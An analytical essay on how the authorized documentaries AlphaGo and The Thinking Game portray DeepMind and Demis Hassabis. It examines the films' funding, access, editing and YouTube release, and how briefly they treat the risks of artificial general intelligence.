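# AlphaGo (2017) and The Thinking Game (2024): how two authorized films present DeepMind's pursuit of artificial general intelligence

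## What are the two films, and what must a viewer know about DeepMind?

*AlphaGo* (2017) and *The Thinking Game* (2024) are feature-length documentaries by the American director Greg Kohs about DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory that Google has owned since 2014. Both are authorized, meaning that the subject cooperated and decided how much access, if any, to give the crew. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and its chief executive until August 2026, made that decision. He appears prominently in the first film and is the central figure of the second.

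*AlphaGo* follows a five-game match of the board game Go, played at a hotel in Seoul in March 2016, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. The film runs 90 minutes, in English and Korean. Besides Lee and Hassabis, it features the DeepMind researchers David Silver and Aja Huang, and Fan Hui, a European champion who lost to the program and then advised the team. Kohs had trained at NFL Films, which makes films about American football, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Ancient Chinese board game treated with NFL-like drama and intrigue* (2017), saw the same handling of suspense here, both during the games and away from them. The film premiered at the Tribeca festival in New York on 21 April 2017; Hassabis, Silver and Fan Hui attended, the American Go E-Journal (2017) reported. It ran in a New York cinema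 from 29 September to 5 October, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo movie screening worldwide* (2017), and also screened in Los Angeles in October. Netflix carried the film from 1 January 2018, and it is now free on YouTube.

*The Thinking Game* is slightly shorter than *AlphaGo*, at 83 minutes, but covers far more time. It follows Hassabis's life, his pursuit of artificial general intelligence, and the years in which his researchers built AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google says it was filmed over five years, and The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026) dates the work from 2018 to 2024. The film premiered at Tribeca on 7 June 2024 and went on sale online in February 2025. British cinemas showed it from 21 March 2025, with only 899 admissions (European Audiovisual Observatory, *The Thinking Game*). Google then released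 it free on DeepMind's YouTube channel to mark AlphaFold's fifth anniversary, on 25 November 2025 according to Google, though some listings give the 26th. By mid-January it had nearly 300 million views, according to Cohen's Wall Street Journal article *There's a Hit Movie Set Deep Inside an AI Lab* (2026). Not every view is a complete viewing, but most of the audience clearly saw the film about seventeen months or more after its premiere, and years after Kohs shot much of it.

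### DeepMind from 2010 to 2026

Gizmodo notes that Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Some accounts also list Peter Thiel, an early investor, as a founder. The founders' stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks. The DeBartolo Performing Arts Center's *The Thinking Game* (2024), a notice for a campus screening, describes the lab's aim in almost the same words. This was an eccentric goal for a company at the time. Hassabis (2023) recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that many people then regarded general AI as "a farfetched science fiction technology".

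The definition requires a wide range of tasks, so a chess program that beats every human alive is not AGI if chess is all it can do. It does not specify whether the human used for comparison is an average adult or an expert, how many tasks make a wide range, or whether physical work counts. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. One person can also use the term for a higher or lower standard in different years, which matters when comparing statements made a decade apart.

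Google bought the company in 2014, with conditions attached. Business Insider's *The documentary about Google DeepMind's 'AlphaGo' algorithm is now available on Netflix* (2018) puts the price at £400 million. AlphaGo played its match against Lee two years after the sale. Go has simple rules but so many possible positions that no computer can search through them all. The Tribeca programmer Hollander noted in *AlphaGo*, written for the festival, that experts had thought machine mastery was at least a decade away. AlphaGo narrowed the search with neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. One network proposed promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and the program searched ahead mainly along the lines they rated highly. AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then from games against itself.

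In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was one that it estimated a human player would choose about once in ten thousand times, and the watching experts gasped. But AlphaGo could only play Go. The idea that its methods would lead to AGI was a hope, and the team was open about it. After the Tribeca screening, Silver told the audience that "we can use AI to win at other things".

DeepMind's next big test was predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Measuring that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids alone, but doesn't show how the chain folds into it.

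The evidence that it worked came from CASP, a contest held every two years in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the predicted positions match the real ones. The first AlphaFold won in 2018 with a score of about 60, and a redesigned version reached 92.4 in 2020, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the lab's history, gives both scores. DeepMind later released about 200 million predicted structures for free.

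In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, under the name Google DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge. In a note to staff that day, he gave speed as a reason and promised products for billions of people alongside research. Kohs was still filming at the time. When he entered the lab in 2018, it did research at some distance from Google's business, but by the time he left in 2024 it had built Gemini, the company's main line of AI models. In October 2024, four months after *The Thinking Game* premiered, Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

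Both films show Hassabis as DeepMind's chief executive, a job he gave up on 5 August 2026. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

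### Four questions about an authorized source

Four questions apply to an authorized film: who granted access, who paid, who could change the edit, and who released it. Historians ask similar questions about authorized biographies, company histories and court chronicles. The questions are worth keeping separate because the answers are often different people and each concerns a different stage of the work.

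Access is permission to film people, rooms and meetings that are closed to other reporters, and it determines what footage can exist. For example, the American Go E-Journal described two scenes around the 37th move in *AlphaGo*: a long shot from above of Lee smoking alone on an empty terrace, then a scene in the AlphaGo team's room where the engineers explain the program's calculation. In these scenes, the viewer hears the engineers' reasoning but sees Lee only from a distance. Such footage can tilt a film toward one side before editing begins. Access also gives a director who hopes to come back a reason to stay on good terms with the host.

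Funding determines whether a film gets made, and often who owns the footage, but a sponsor may pay and then leave the director alone. Editorial control is the power to decide what stays in the finished film. It can be a contractual right to the final cut, a narrower right to remove trade secrets, or just a friendly viewing at which the host makes suggestions. A viewer cannot tell which arrangement applied by watching the film. DeepMind would have had an ordinary reason to want the right to remove trade secrets. Kohs told Ain't It Cool News, in *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*, that he could go anywhere in the lab, but that the work was so confidential that he could not tell one research team what another was doing.

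Release is the easiest of the four to check. A film's publisher chooses the date and occasion of its release, and a subject that publishes a film about itself is at least content with the result.

People who argue about these films tend to label them without considering this background. HanCinema's *Documentary About Go Champ Lee Se-dol to Premiere at Tribeca* dismissed *AlphaGo* as "essentially an extended promo" before its premiere, while The Express Tribune held that critics who call *The Thinking Game* advertising miss the point. Either label may be fair, but neither helps a viewer much in deciding whether to believe a particular scene or what to make of a subject that never comes up.

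### How an accurate film can mislead

Suppose a shipyard invites a filmmaker to record the building of a ferry. Over two years she films forty meetings of the design board, thirty-one about speed and cost and nine about lifeboats. At three of the lifeboat meetings, the manager declares that none of his ships will sail without a lifeboat place for every passenger. At the other six, he puts off the decision. The finished film has room for four meetings, and she uses three about speed and one in which the manager makes his declaration about lifeboats.

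Every scene in that film happened, and every word is as he spoke it. Lifeboats come up in a quarter of the meetings on screen, slightly more than the nine in forty in real life. A viewer will still believe that the yard settled the matter early and firmly, when it usually put off the decision. A viewer would find the problem by reading the minutes of the other meetings, not by checking each scene.

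The filmmaker in this story could have made these choices without obeying anyone or wishing to flatter, because a man making a firm promise is better footage than a man postponing an item to next month. Real editors face the same pressure. Kohs told Ain't It Cool News that test audiences couldn't follow early cuts of *The Thinking Game*, so he pared them back. He also said that DeepMind had many lines of research under way when he started, and that within the first year of filming he and his producer, Gary Krieg, had pinned up a card with a doodle of a medal, a private bet that the protein team might win a Nobel Prize. The finished film is largely about that team, which was a sensible choice for a story but makes the film a poor guide to how often the lab's projects succeed.

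The same effect appeared outside the films in August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis explained the change of leadership in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of messages on Google's blog. The post is a house-made record, meaning a podcast, video or post that DeepMind or Google commissions or publishes. They wrote about momentum, great progress on new models and Hassabis's wish to concentrate on the larger questions. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported the change for Fortune the same day. She added that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its planned June launch, and that Google had lost Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, to OpenAI and Jumper to Anthropic. The two messages mention none of this. Her report does not prove that the delays and departures caused the change, and Hassabis may have meant everything he wrote, but someone who read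 only Google's post would not know to ask whether they did.

### Why the comparison must come from the same years

A viewer who wants to know what an authorized film left out needs a record that its subject did not control. For Hassabis's views, the best available record is the less controlled interview, in which someone outside DeepMind and Google chooses the questions and publishes the result. Hassabis still controls his answers, and the journalist chooses what to include.

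Interviews that Hassabis gave in 2016 or 2017 are better evidence of what *AlphaGo* left out than his later statements. In April 2023 he wrote to his staff that "AI - and ultimately AGI" could transform society in the coming years, and in August 2026 he told them that AGI felt "close at hand". *AlphaGo* is much calmer than the second remark, but this does not show that Kohs cut the urgent parts, because the ten years of progress in AI between the match in Seoul and that message could account for the whole difference. If Hassabis voiced a fear to a newspaper in the same months in which the crew was following him, and the film contains no trace of it, then a change of mind is an unlikely explanation.

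*The Thinking Game* makes this harder because it was filmed from 2018 to 2024. In those years OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged its two laboratories, and AGI went from a specialist term to a common one in the news. Because so much changed, a scene from 2019 should be compared with an interview from 2019, not one from just any year of filming, if the scene can be dated. Events on screen sometimes establish the date, as the 2020 CASP result does for the AlphaFold scenes.

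A gap between film and interview can have several causes, even when both are well dated. An editor may have cut the remark, or Hassabis may never have made it on camera because nobody asked. He may also have spoken differently to a director he trusted than to a reporter he had just met. Agreement between film and interview is good evidence that the film presents his public position fairly, but much weaker evidence of what he said when neither the crew nor the journalist was present.

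## Who asked for the films, who made them and who released them?

Both films began as insiders' ideas. Before the match in Seoul, Hassabis asked Google Creative Lab, Google's in-house film and advertising team, whether it had a camera crew free to record the event. Gary Krieg, who later produced both documentaries, was at the Lab when the request came in. He told Ain't It Cool News that Kohs had worked for the Lab too, so "we knew he was a trusted filmmaker". Krieg and Kohs had met earlier while making commercials, some for Nike.

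Hassabis had asked only for a recording of the match. Krieg and his colleagues thought the story would be more complete if the crew also went to London in the weeks beforehand to film "code lock", the point after which the engineers could no longer change the program. Krieg said that by the second day in Seoul they could see they had a feature film. The Express Tribune's retelling of Cohen's Wall Street Journal article also describes an archival recording that grew into a documentary, but says DeepMind invited Kohs directly. Krieg's account is firsthand and more specific.

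People at Google requested the shoot and chose the director, as most companies would for filming in their own offices. Nobody planned a feature at the start, which counts somewhat in the film's favor. When the crew filmed the engineers in London, neither the crew nor the engineers knew who would win.

The listings cited here for *AlphaGo* don't mention that one of its producers was at Google when the work began, so anyone who read only them would take the film for an ordinary independent production. Moxie Pictures lists itself as the production company, with Dan Levinson and Robert Fernandez as executive producers and Krieg, Josh Rosen and Kevin Proudfoot as producers. Kohs was his own director of photography. *AlphaGo (film)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article, adds a second production company, Reel As Dirt, and names Netflix as the distributor. ROCO Films handled educational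 and international rights, as well as licenses for sponsored screenings.

It is not known who paid for *AlphaGo*. Google presumably paid for the first shoot, since its own team sent the crew. After that, Moxie may have financed the feature and sold it, or Google may have hired Moxie to make it, much as it would for a commercial. The film is now free on DeepMind's YouTube channel, which suggests the company holds at least some of the rights, but it could have acquired them at any point.

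### Filming inside the lab, 2018 to 2024

After *AlphaGo*, Kohs and Krieg filmed DeepMind's other research. The Express Tribune traces the second film to nearly a decade before it became a hit, when Hassabis asked Kohs how one would document a scientific turning point comparable to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. The comparison also appears in the film. Hassabis was in effect asking for a historical record made before the outcome was known, and assuming that the work would deserve one.

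Footage shot on those terms has an advantage over the usual company history, which people tell after they know the outcome. Krieg said that on the first day of filming the AlphaFold team, nobody expected a Nobel Prize, and the problem looked as if it would take many years. Kohs recalled filming more head-scratching than anything else. A researcher who looks lost in footage from 2018 can't have been posing for an audience that already knew about the prize. This advantage doesn't necessarily extend to the editing, which came later.

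Kohs described his access as "full", and the details largely support him. The Express Tribune reported that he could enter secure areas that DeepMind hid even from some of its own staff. He rode along on Hassabis's commutes and filmed him at home without a crew, often between ten at night and four in the morning. Few executives allow that. But when Kohs spoke of going anywhere, he meant the lab and its research teams. He did not claim to have filmed DeepMind's negotiations with Google over money, control or safety, and access to the lab would not have covered talks held elsewhere.

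The rule against telling one team what another was doing kept Kohs from using one of the most useful techniques in reporting, which is to take what one person says to someone who may disagree. If a researcher had told him that a neighboring project was getting nowhere, he could have filmed the remark but could not have asked the project's team about it.

Early on, Krieg said, Hassabis told the filmmakers to "focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it." Krieg liked the idea because it put people at the center of the story. The advice also suited DeepMind. Competitors would want to know the lab's methods, so a film about motives would have fewer secrets to remove. As the lab's founder, Hassabis is also unusually well placed to explain why it does its work, and viewers cannot easily check his explanation. The filmmakers took the advice gladly, and there is no sign that it was an order,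 though it came from the man who had let them in.

The filmmakers were evidently on friendly terms with Hassabis. They gave their card with the doodled medal a code name, "ABBA", so that nobody would guess their hopes for the protein team. When Hassabis asked what the card was, they said only "that's ABBA". He is unlikely to have minded this secret, but the exchange shows that he saw the board where they kept their notes and that they did not tell him everything about the film they had in mind.

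Kohs admitted that he did not understand much of the science. He looked up terms in his hotel room, read transcripts of meetings and asked researchers to explain things as if to a five-year-old. In a statement printed in Elon University's *'The Thinking Game' award-winning documentary coming to Elon on Oct. 17*, he described working around the problem by filming scientists' faces during silences that lasted minutes, looking for frustration, confusion, excitement or doubt. He had done something similar at NFL Films, where, according to The Express Tribune, he scurried around stadiums with what the crew called the "weasel cam", looking for emotion away from the play.

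This method makes the film a good record of how people looked and sounded at the time, but a weaker guide to whether their technical claims were right, because Kohs relied on the same people to explain those claims to him. This hardly matters for AlphaFold, since the CASP contest checked its predictions against laboratory measurements. Claims about how near AGI is, or how safely the lab could build it, had no comparable independent check.

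### Credits, money and copyright

The production of *The Thinking Game* is better documented than that of *AlphaGo*. The Film Collaborative offers the film for exhibition, and its page credits Kohs as director, cinematographer and co-producer, Krieg as producer, and Tom Dore and Jonathan Fildes as executive producers. Mansel Stimpson's review in Film Review Daily lists Tara Struthers as a second producer.

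An "executive producer" can be an investor, the head of a production company, or the person who looks after a project for the paying client, so it matters who employed Fildes and Dore. In November 2023 the agency Gramafilm made nine short films to promote the lab. The credits, reproduced in Ads of the World's *Inside Google DeepMind* (2023), list four people on the DeepMind side, including a "Jonathan Filde" as creative leader. This is almost certainly Fildes with a letter missing. If so, one of the two executive producers worked for the subject of the film, in a creative job, while Kohs was still shooting it. Dore's employer is unknown.

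Three production companies worked on *The Thinking Game*. Reel As Dirt, which is probably Kohs's own company, is the only one also credited on *AlphaGo*. It is unclear who owns Cityspeak Films. The third, Across the Pond, is missing from some listings. Stimpson's review calls it "Across the Road", but the Kris Yotam wiki's page on the film lists it as Across the Pond Productions.

Across the Pond has long-standing ties to Google. In its trade directory entry, APA's *Across the Pond*, the agency says it "started life inside Google" and still works with the company. Robert Waddilove, its creative director for ten years, says it grew from a two-person production company working in-house at Google to an agency of 50 people in London, San Francisco and Singapore. Deep Tech Week's *Across the Pond* says that chief executive Julie Cohen founded the agency in 2009, and lists Google DeepMind among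 its clients. The agency calls itself independent, and nothing suggests that Google owns it. But DeepMind is a client it would like to keep, so it would be surprising if the agency insisted on a scene that DeepMind wanted cut. How much work the agency did on the film is not documented.

According to The Express Tribune's account of Cohen's article, Google funded *The Thinking Game* and kept the copyright. The copyright claim is supported by the film's Apple TV listing, which reads "© 2024 DeepMind Technologies Limited and/or its affiliates". DeepMind Technologies Limited is the lab's legal name as a British company. The budget is unknown.

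A film's copyright owner can normally decide where it appears, who may reuse the footage and whether a different version may be released. Control over other versions matters here because Kohs shot for more than five years and the finished film runs for less than an hour and a half. Unless his contract says otherwise, DeepMind presumably owns the unused footage too, and a historian who wants to see it would have to ask the company. The copyright line does not show who made the final decisions about the edit.

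### Release and the 300 million views

For its first year and a half, *The Thinking Game* was released much like any small documentary. It played at festivals and then on campuses, including an October 2024 screening at Elon University that the university called one of the first of its kind in the country. It went on sale on Amazon, iTunes and Google on 7 February 2025. The In Real Life Movie Club brought it to cinemas in the United States, according to Selig Film News. Dartmouth Films, which specializes in independent documentaries, distributed it in Britain and promised a "sprint toward creating the smartest machine in the world" in its publicity.

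The Thinking Game reached a large audience only with its free release on YouTube. Google announced the release in a short post, where it credited "the award-winning team behind AlphaGo" but did not mention that it had paid for the film or that DeepMind owned it. A viewer who came from that post would know whose channel the film was on, a strong hint of the connection, but could easily have taken it for an independent documentary that the lab was pleased to host.

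*Ivanka Trump Congratulates Google DeepMind CEO* (Benzinga, 2025) reports that Hassabis announced the film had passed 200 million views "in just 4 weeks" and recommended it as holiday viewing. By mid-January 2026 the count was close to 300 million. For comparison, ROCO Films puts the worldwide audience for the whole Seoul match at just over 280 million.

Advertising could have raised the film's view count beyond the number of people who sought it out. YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* explains that when a video runs as an ad on the site, YouTube may add views of the ad to the video's own count. Google owns YouTube, so it could have promoted the film there without paying an outside company. An ordinary view didn't require much commitment either. Under the rules then in force, a person had to start the video and watch for a minimum time that YouTube never published. PPC Land, a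 trade site on online advertising, notes that the commonly cited figure is thirty seconds, well under one percent of the film.

The film's viewing figures suggest that paid promotion contributed to its audience. Marcus Chen, an executive at the video company FindTube.ai, wrote about the film on 17 February 2026 and recorded 301,913,693 views and 189,405 likes. That is one like for about every 1,600 views, whereas a popular video that people choose to watch often gets one for every hundred views or fewer. The film gained about seven million views a day in its first four weeks and several million a day until the middle of January, but it seems to have gained well under a million a day in the following month. Such a drop fits a paid campaign, which stops when its budget runs out, better than word of mouth, which usually fades more gradually.

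Both patterns could have innocent explanations. People who watch on a television rarely press the like button, and YouTube's system can recommend a video widely for weeks and then stop. The January figure is also approximate, so the slowdown may have been less sudden than it looks. The congratulations from Ivanka Trump that gave Benzinga its headline can't explain the early surge, since they came after the film had passed 200 million views. There is no known direct evidence of an advertising campaign, such as a statement from Google or a copy of an ad. Paid promotion still probably explains a good part of the total, and it would be a mistake to quote 300 million as the number of people who watched the film. But even if nine in ten views came from ads, the remaining 30 million would make it one of the most widely seen documentaries about an AI company.

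### Who controlled what

The table gives answers to the four questions about an authorized film. "Documented" means that a participant, press report or published listing supports the answer, and "inferred" means that it fits the known facts but nobody involved has confirmed it.

| Question | *AlphaGo* (2017) | *The Thinking Game* (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted access? | Hassabis, who asked Google Creative Lab for a crew (documented) | Hassabis (documented) |
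| Who paid? | Google, for the first shoot (inferred); the rest of the funding and the budget are unknown | Google (documented); the budget is unknown |
| Who could change the edit? | Unknown | Final cut unknown; DeepMind probably checked for trade secrets (inferred) |
| Who released it? | Netflix, then DeepMind's YouTube channel (documented) | Several small distributors, then DeepMind's YouTube channel (documented) |

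The row about the edit matters most for judging what is missing from the films, but it contains the least information. The inference about trade secrets rests on the confidentiality rule and on Fildes's apparent job at DeepMind, since an executive producer on the staff would normally see a film before its release. But checking a cut for secrets gives much less control than deciding what the film is about. When Krieg and Kohs spoke to Ain't It Cool News, neither mentioned who had approved the final version, and their interviewer, Eric McClanahan, did not ask.

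The case for the filmmakers' independence therefore rests on how they worked and what they put on screen. By their own account, they could move freely around the building and planned their story on a board written in a code they kept secret from Hassabis. They began following the protein team when success looked remote, and they filmed its setbacks. The changes to the edit that Kohs has described were made because test audiences could not follow the science. The Express Tribune concedes that the film is "undeniably flattering" but argues that it shows the doubts and obsessions of the people involved, and that Hassabis had trusted Kohs for his eye for emotion, not for corporate messaging. Stimpson also found the film an honest account rather than propaganda.

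Much of this is persuasive about individual scenes, but less so about the choice of subjects. A company that wanted only an advertisement would not have needed to allow filming in its chief executive's house at three in the morning. But filming setbacks does not show much independence when the story ends in a Nobel Prize, because a triumph is more moving if the audience has seen the team fail first. A scene that stayed in even though DeepMind had reason to dislike it would be stronger evidence, and neither Kohs nor Krieg mentioned one in that interview. DeepMind also knew how Kohs had portrayed it in *AlphaGo* before it agreed to another film. The Express Tribune reports that *AlphaGo* cemented the lab's trust in him and led to his unusual clearance for the second film.

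Kohs's earlier films make it harder to attribute his warm portrait of Hassabis simply to Google's influence. He describes himself as having always been "off the grid" as a filmmaker, and he chose his subjects long before he was involved with DeepMind. *Song Sung Blue* (2008) is a documentary about a couple who performed as a Neil Diamond tribute act. He told McClanahan that he made it because "I just wanted to help them". *The Great Alone* is about Lance Mackey, a cancer survivor who won the Iditarod dog-sled race four times. Kohs likes the people he films and wants audiences to like them too. He would very probably have made a warm film about Hassabis whoever was paying. Google had known his work since before the match in Seoul, so it had good reason to expect such a film without asking for it.

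## What does AlphaGo say about AGI and its dangers?

Nobody in *AlphaGo* refers to AGI by that name, at least in English. Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine-made transcript without speaker names and with much of the Korean garbled, includes "general AI" once, near the beginning, and "full AI" once, in the middle. Hassabis still makes DeepMind's goal clear early on, and by the end several speakers are drawing conclusions from the match about AI in general.

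### From Breakout to the last game

The film opens with Go players describing their game as something close to a spiritual exercise. Hassabis then recalls buying his first computer at eight with his winnings from a chess tournament, and explains that games suit AI research because many have scores, which make progress easy to measure. His example is Breakout, an old video game in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to break through a wall. DeepMind's program received only the pixels on the screen, with no explanation of the controls or the aim. After 100 games it missed the ball most of the time, and after 300 it played about as well as any human. After another 200 it had learned to dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball behind the wall, a strategy its developers did not know. Hassabis calls this instructive about "the potential for general AI".

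The Breakout result shows that a program can find a good strategy that nobody gave it. But Breakout was convenient because it has a score, and most of the problems people would want general AI to solve don't have one, which limits what the result proves.

The Apollo line follows a few minutes later, around Fan Hui's first visit to the lab. Hassabis says DeepMind is like "an Apollo program effort for AI", and that its mission is to understand intelligence, recreate it artificially and then use it to help society with other problems. The film's YouTube description credits the words to him. He had said nearly the same thing in a lecture at the University of Oxford (2016) on 24 February, two weeks before the match, so it was a stock line and Kohs did not draw it out of him. The comparison is flattering, since the Moon landings were a vast and mostly admired effort. But AGI has no agreed finish,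 as the landings did, and its dangers would reach people who never volunteered, while Apollo's physical dangers fell mainly on astronauts who had. By the second film, Hassabis was using the Manhattan Project as his comparison instead.

Another speaker calls AlphaGo a significant step towards programs that learn for themselves and make breakthroughs in science and medicine. Later work partly supports this. Dean (2026), a researcher who teaches AlphaGo to students at Cornell, explains in the note *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Go is unusually well suited to planning because its rules are exact and the only reward is a win. DeepMind's later programs extended the approach to chess, shogi and Atari games, and versions built for particular problems, such as the layout of computer chips, brought improvements of 5 to 30 percent. But despite its name, AlphaFold, the lab's most celebrated success,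 does not seem to Dean to build on AlphaGo's ideas.

Fan Hui is the first person in the film to lose to AlphaGo. When he learned that DeepMind wanted him to play its program, he assumed he would win because it was "just a program". He lost all five games. At one point he went out alone for about an hour, and he recalls feeling that he no longer understood himself. He came back unhappy to have lost but glad of a place in history, and later agreed to help DeepMind find the program's weaknesses. He narrates much of the film from then on, so viewers hear about Lee's defeats from someone who also lost to the program and is grateful for the experience.

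Before the match, Lee predicts that he will win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1. After he loses the first game, a speaker from DeepMind says that people naturally want the human to win, but that humans made AlphaGo, its data and its algorithms, so its victory is a human achievement.

Move 37 comes in the second game, starting at about 49:30 in the film by Dean's timing. Lee is out smoking when the program plays it, so Kohs can show the commentators' bafflement first and then Lee's face. Dean explains that the famous estimate of one in ten thousand came from a network trained to imitate some 30 million moves by strong human players. It measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Lee says he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities until this move convinced him that it was creative. He thought for more than 12 minutes before replying. He lost that game and the third, which decided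 the match.

In the fourth game Lee plays move 78, a wedge into Black's territory that the commentators had not found. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances soon drops sharply, it starts making moves that look absurd, and it resigns. The engineers discover afterwards that the program had given Lee's move a probability of 0.007 percent, lower than that of move 37. Lee says that winning once is enough. In the fifth game AlphaGo again makes moves that look like mistakes, but it wins.

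Near the end of the film, a speaker says that move 37 gave Lee a new way of seeing Go, which led to move 78. The speaker says Lee's "humanness was expanded" by playing a machine, and hopes the technology will do the same for everyone. Lee says he has found his reason for playing Go. In the closing speech, at about 1:26 in shira.club's *AlphaGo (2017) English Subtitles*, the speaker says AlphaGo revealed something beautiful and that "maybe it's just the beginning." Fan almost certainly gives this closing speech, since Lee speaks Korean in the film, although Brenden Lake attributes part of it to Lee in his review for MIT Technology Review.

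The fourth game gives little support to the idea that playing AlphaGo made Lee better. Before leaving London, the team knew that AlphaGo could badly misjudge certain positions and that there was no time to fix this fully. Lee may have won because he learned something from his three defeats, because he found the fault the engineers feared, or both, and one win in five games isn't enough evidence to tell.

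### Under two minutes on risk

The film discusses danger between the second and third games. The discussion runs to about 265 words, a little under two minutes at an ordinary speaking pace, or about 2 percent of the film. Just before it, someone describes feeling elated and a little scared by AlphaGo, and says a machine that learns on its own frightens people. A DeepMind engineer then remarks that AlphaGo is a very simple program, nowhere close to full AI, but that commentators have begun calling it "he" and "she".

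The next speakers develop that remark, saying that thinking of AI systems as people makes it harder to understand their effects, and that any conversation about risk brings up the Terminator with its glowing red eyes, when present AI is closer to "a smart washing machine". The only sentence that concedes a serious danger comes next. A speaker says people are right to worry that developers who keep improving these systems might miss the threshold at which the systems become dangerous. The good news, in this account, is that some people are already thinking about it. A speaker from DeepMind, probably Hassabis, adds that "we're leading the discussion" on a possible working group in which the heads of research at companies such as IBM and Microsoft would agree on best practices and make sure that AI is used ethically. The last speaker before the third game begins praises the researchers who already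 talk with academics about the long term.

The remark about a threshold probably refers to loss of control, meaning harm that occurs because people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, but the speaker never says what would happen after the threshold is crossed. Misuse, meaning harm from people using AI for bad ends such as weapons or surveillance, comes up only if the word "ethically" covers it.

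A cast list on willcodefor.beer credits Nick Bostrom and Martin Rees, who could both have said much more about the dangers. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a book about how machines far more capable than humans might escape human control. Rees, an astronomer, has written for years about threats to human survival. Neither the transcript nor the cast list shows which lines are theirs. The remarks about the threshold and about academics would suit either man, as would a comment during the fifth game that machines will win our confidence by often guessing better than we can. Without DeepMind's proposal, the risk passage is only about 200 words long, and at least one other speaker seems to share it. Neither man can have had much more than a minute on the subject, even though Bostrom, at least, was best known for it.

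The proposed working group became the Partnership on AI, which researchers from Amazon, DeepMind and Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft announced on 28 September 2016, about six months after the match. It would formulate best practices (DeepMind, 2016). The film premiered seven months after the announcement, so audiences heard a tentative suggestion that the companies had already acted on. It counts in DeepMind's favor that it followed through. But the proposal left the companies building the technology responsible for ensuring good conduct, and nobody in the passage asks what would happen if one of them refused to follow the agreed practices, or whether a government should have a say.

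On the day of Lee's third defeat, Le Roux (2016) reported in *Rise of the Machines*, for the news agency AFP, that experts saw the result as a reason to keep AI under human control and a sign that the field was moving faster than most people had thought. The film accompanies talk of the future with the reassurance that AI is "still very limited in its power". Both descriptions were accurate in 2016. AlphaGo could only play Go and was no danger to anyone, but it had arrived a decade earlier than expected, which was a reason to be concerned about the next program.

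### What the engineers fear

The most useful material on danger in *AlphaGo* lies outside those two minutes, in scenes where nobody is discussing danger. As the team prepares for Seoul, an engineer explains that the program is generally superhuman but has "tricky lumps" of knowledge that it handles very poorly. The team struggles to predict when the program will run into one. When it does, it can become "completely delusional" and treat a dead group of stones as alive. In a recent evaluation match, the program had lost one of two games in a way that would have embarrassed the team in public.

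The fifth game shows a related problem. For most of it, the engineers believe that AlphaGo has misread the board, but it turns out to be winning. One of them admits afterwards that none of them know Go well enough to judge its play accurately. The engineers could not explain why the program failed in the fourth game, and they mistook its success in the fifth for failure. Both are central difficulties in keeping a capable AI system under control. The engineers say they are afraid of embarrassment, which was the worst that could happen with a board game. No one on screen asks what the same ignorance would mean if the system were running something important.

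Other people in the film are the ones who express fear of the machine itself. A Korean commentator finds it scary that an apparent mistake might have been calculated. A reporter describes a heavy sadness across the whole floor after the second game, and meets a colleague who wanted to talk about the technology but became melancholy instead. Lee speaks of feeling helpless and afraid after his defeats, and wonders whether humans are weak.

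The people from DeepMind mostly feel sorry for Lee. Hassabis, a games player himself, is "ambivalent" about winning. Another member of the team could not celebrate after watching a man try so hard and be so disappointed. (Lake attributes a version of this line to Hassabis, but the philosopher Carissa Véliz, in Practical Ethics' *A Sad Victory* (2019), attributes it to an unnamed colleague, which fits the transcript better.) When AlphaGo starts to go wrong in the fourth game, one engineer's stomach sinks, but he is also relieved that Lee has a chance.

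These feelings look sincere and make the engineers likable, but they also affect how a viewer judges the risk. The frightened people don't know how the program works, while the people who do are kind and calm, so fear seems like a natural reaction that better information would cure. Kohs may not have planned this, since he was filming a match, and losing upsets people whether or not the winner is dangerous. Still, compassion for a beaten opponent is not evidence of whether a company can build AGI safely.

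Véliz drew a different conclusion from the same scenes. She had followed the match in the news without feeling much, but the sadness of nearly everyone on screen astonished her. She wrote that the sadness might be mere sympathy or nostalgia, but might also be "a kind of warning" that some technology does not improve people's lives. Her response is good evidence that the film is not simply an advertisement, because the grief she noticed takes up far more of the finished cut than the two minutes on risk.

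### The reviews, and the reply that it is a film about a match

Most of the reviewers who mentioned AI's dangers thought Kohs had passed over them lightly. Science & Film's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* says the film makes only "passing mention" of the need for companies to agree on ethical limits. Its reviewer thought Kohs had accepted the idea that machines will help humans be better humans. The reviewer found it amazing that Kohs was in the conference rooms at all, but complained that he seldom left them. The reviewer for Reporter, a student magazine at the Rochester Institute of Technology, also noticed how little the film covers AI's dangers but liked this, writing that it makes a compelling case for AI without putting it in a negative light.

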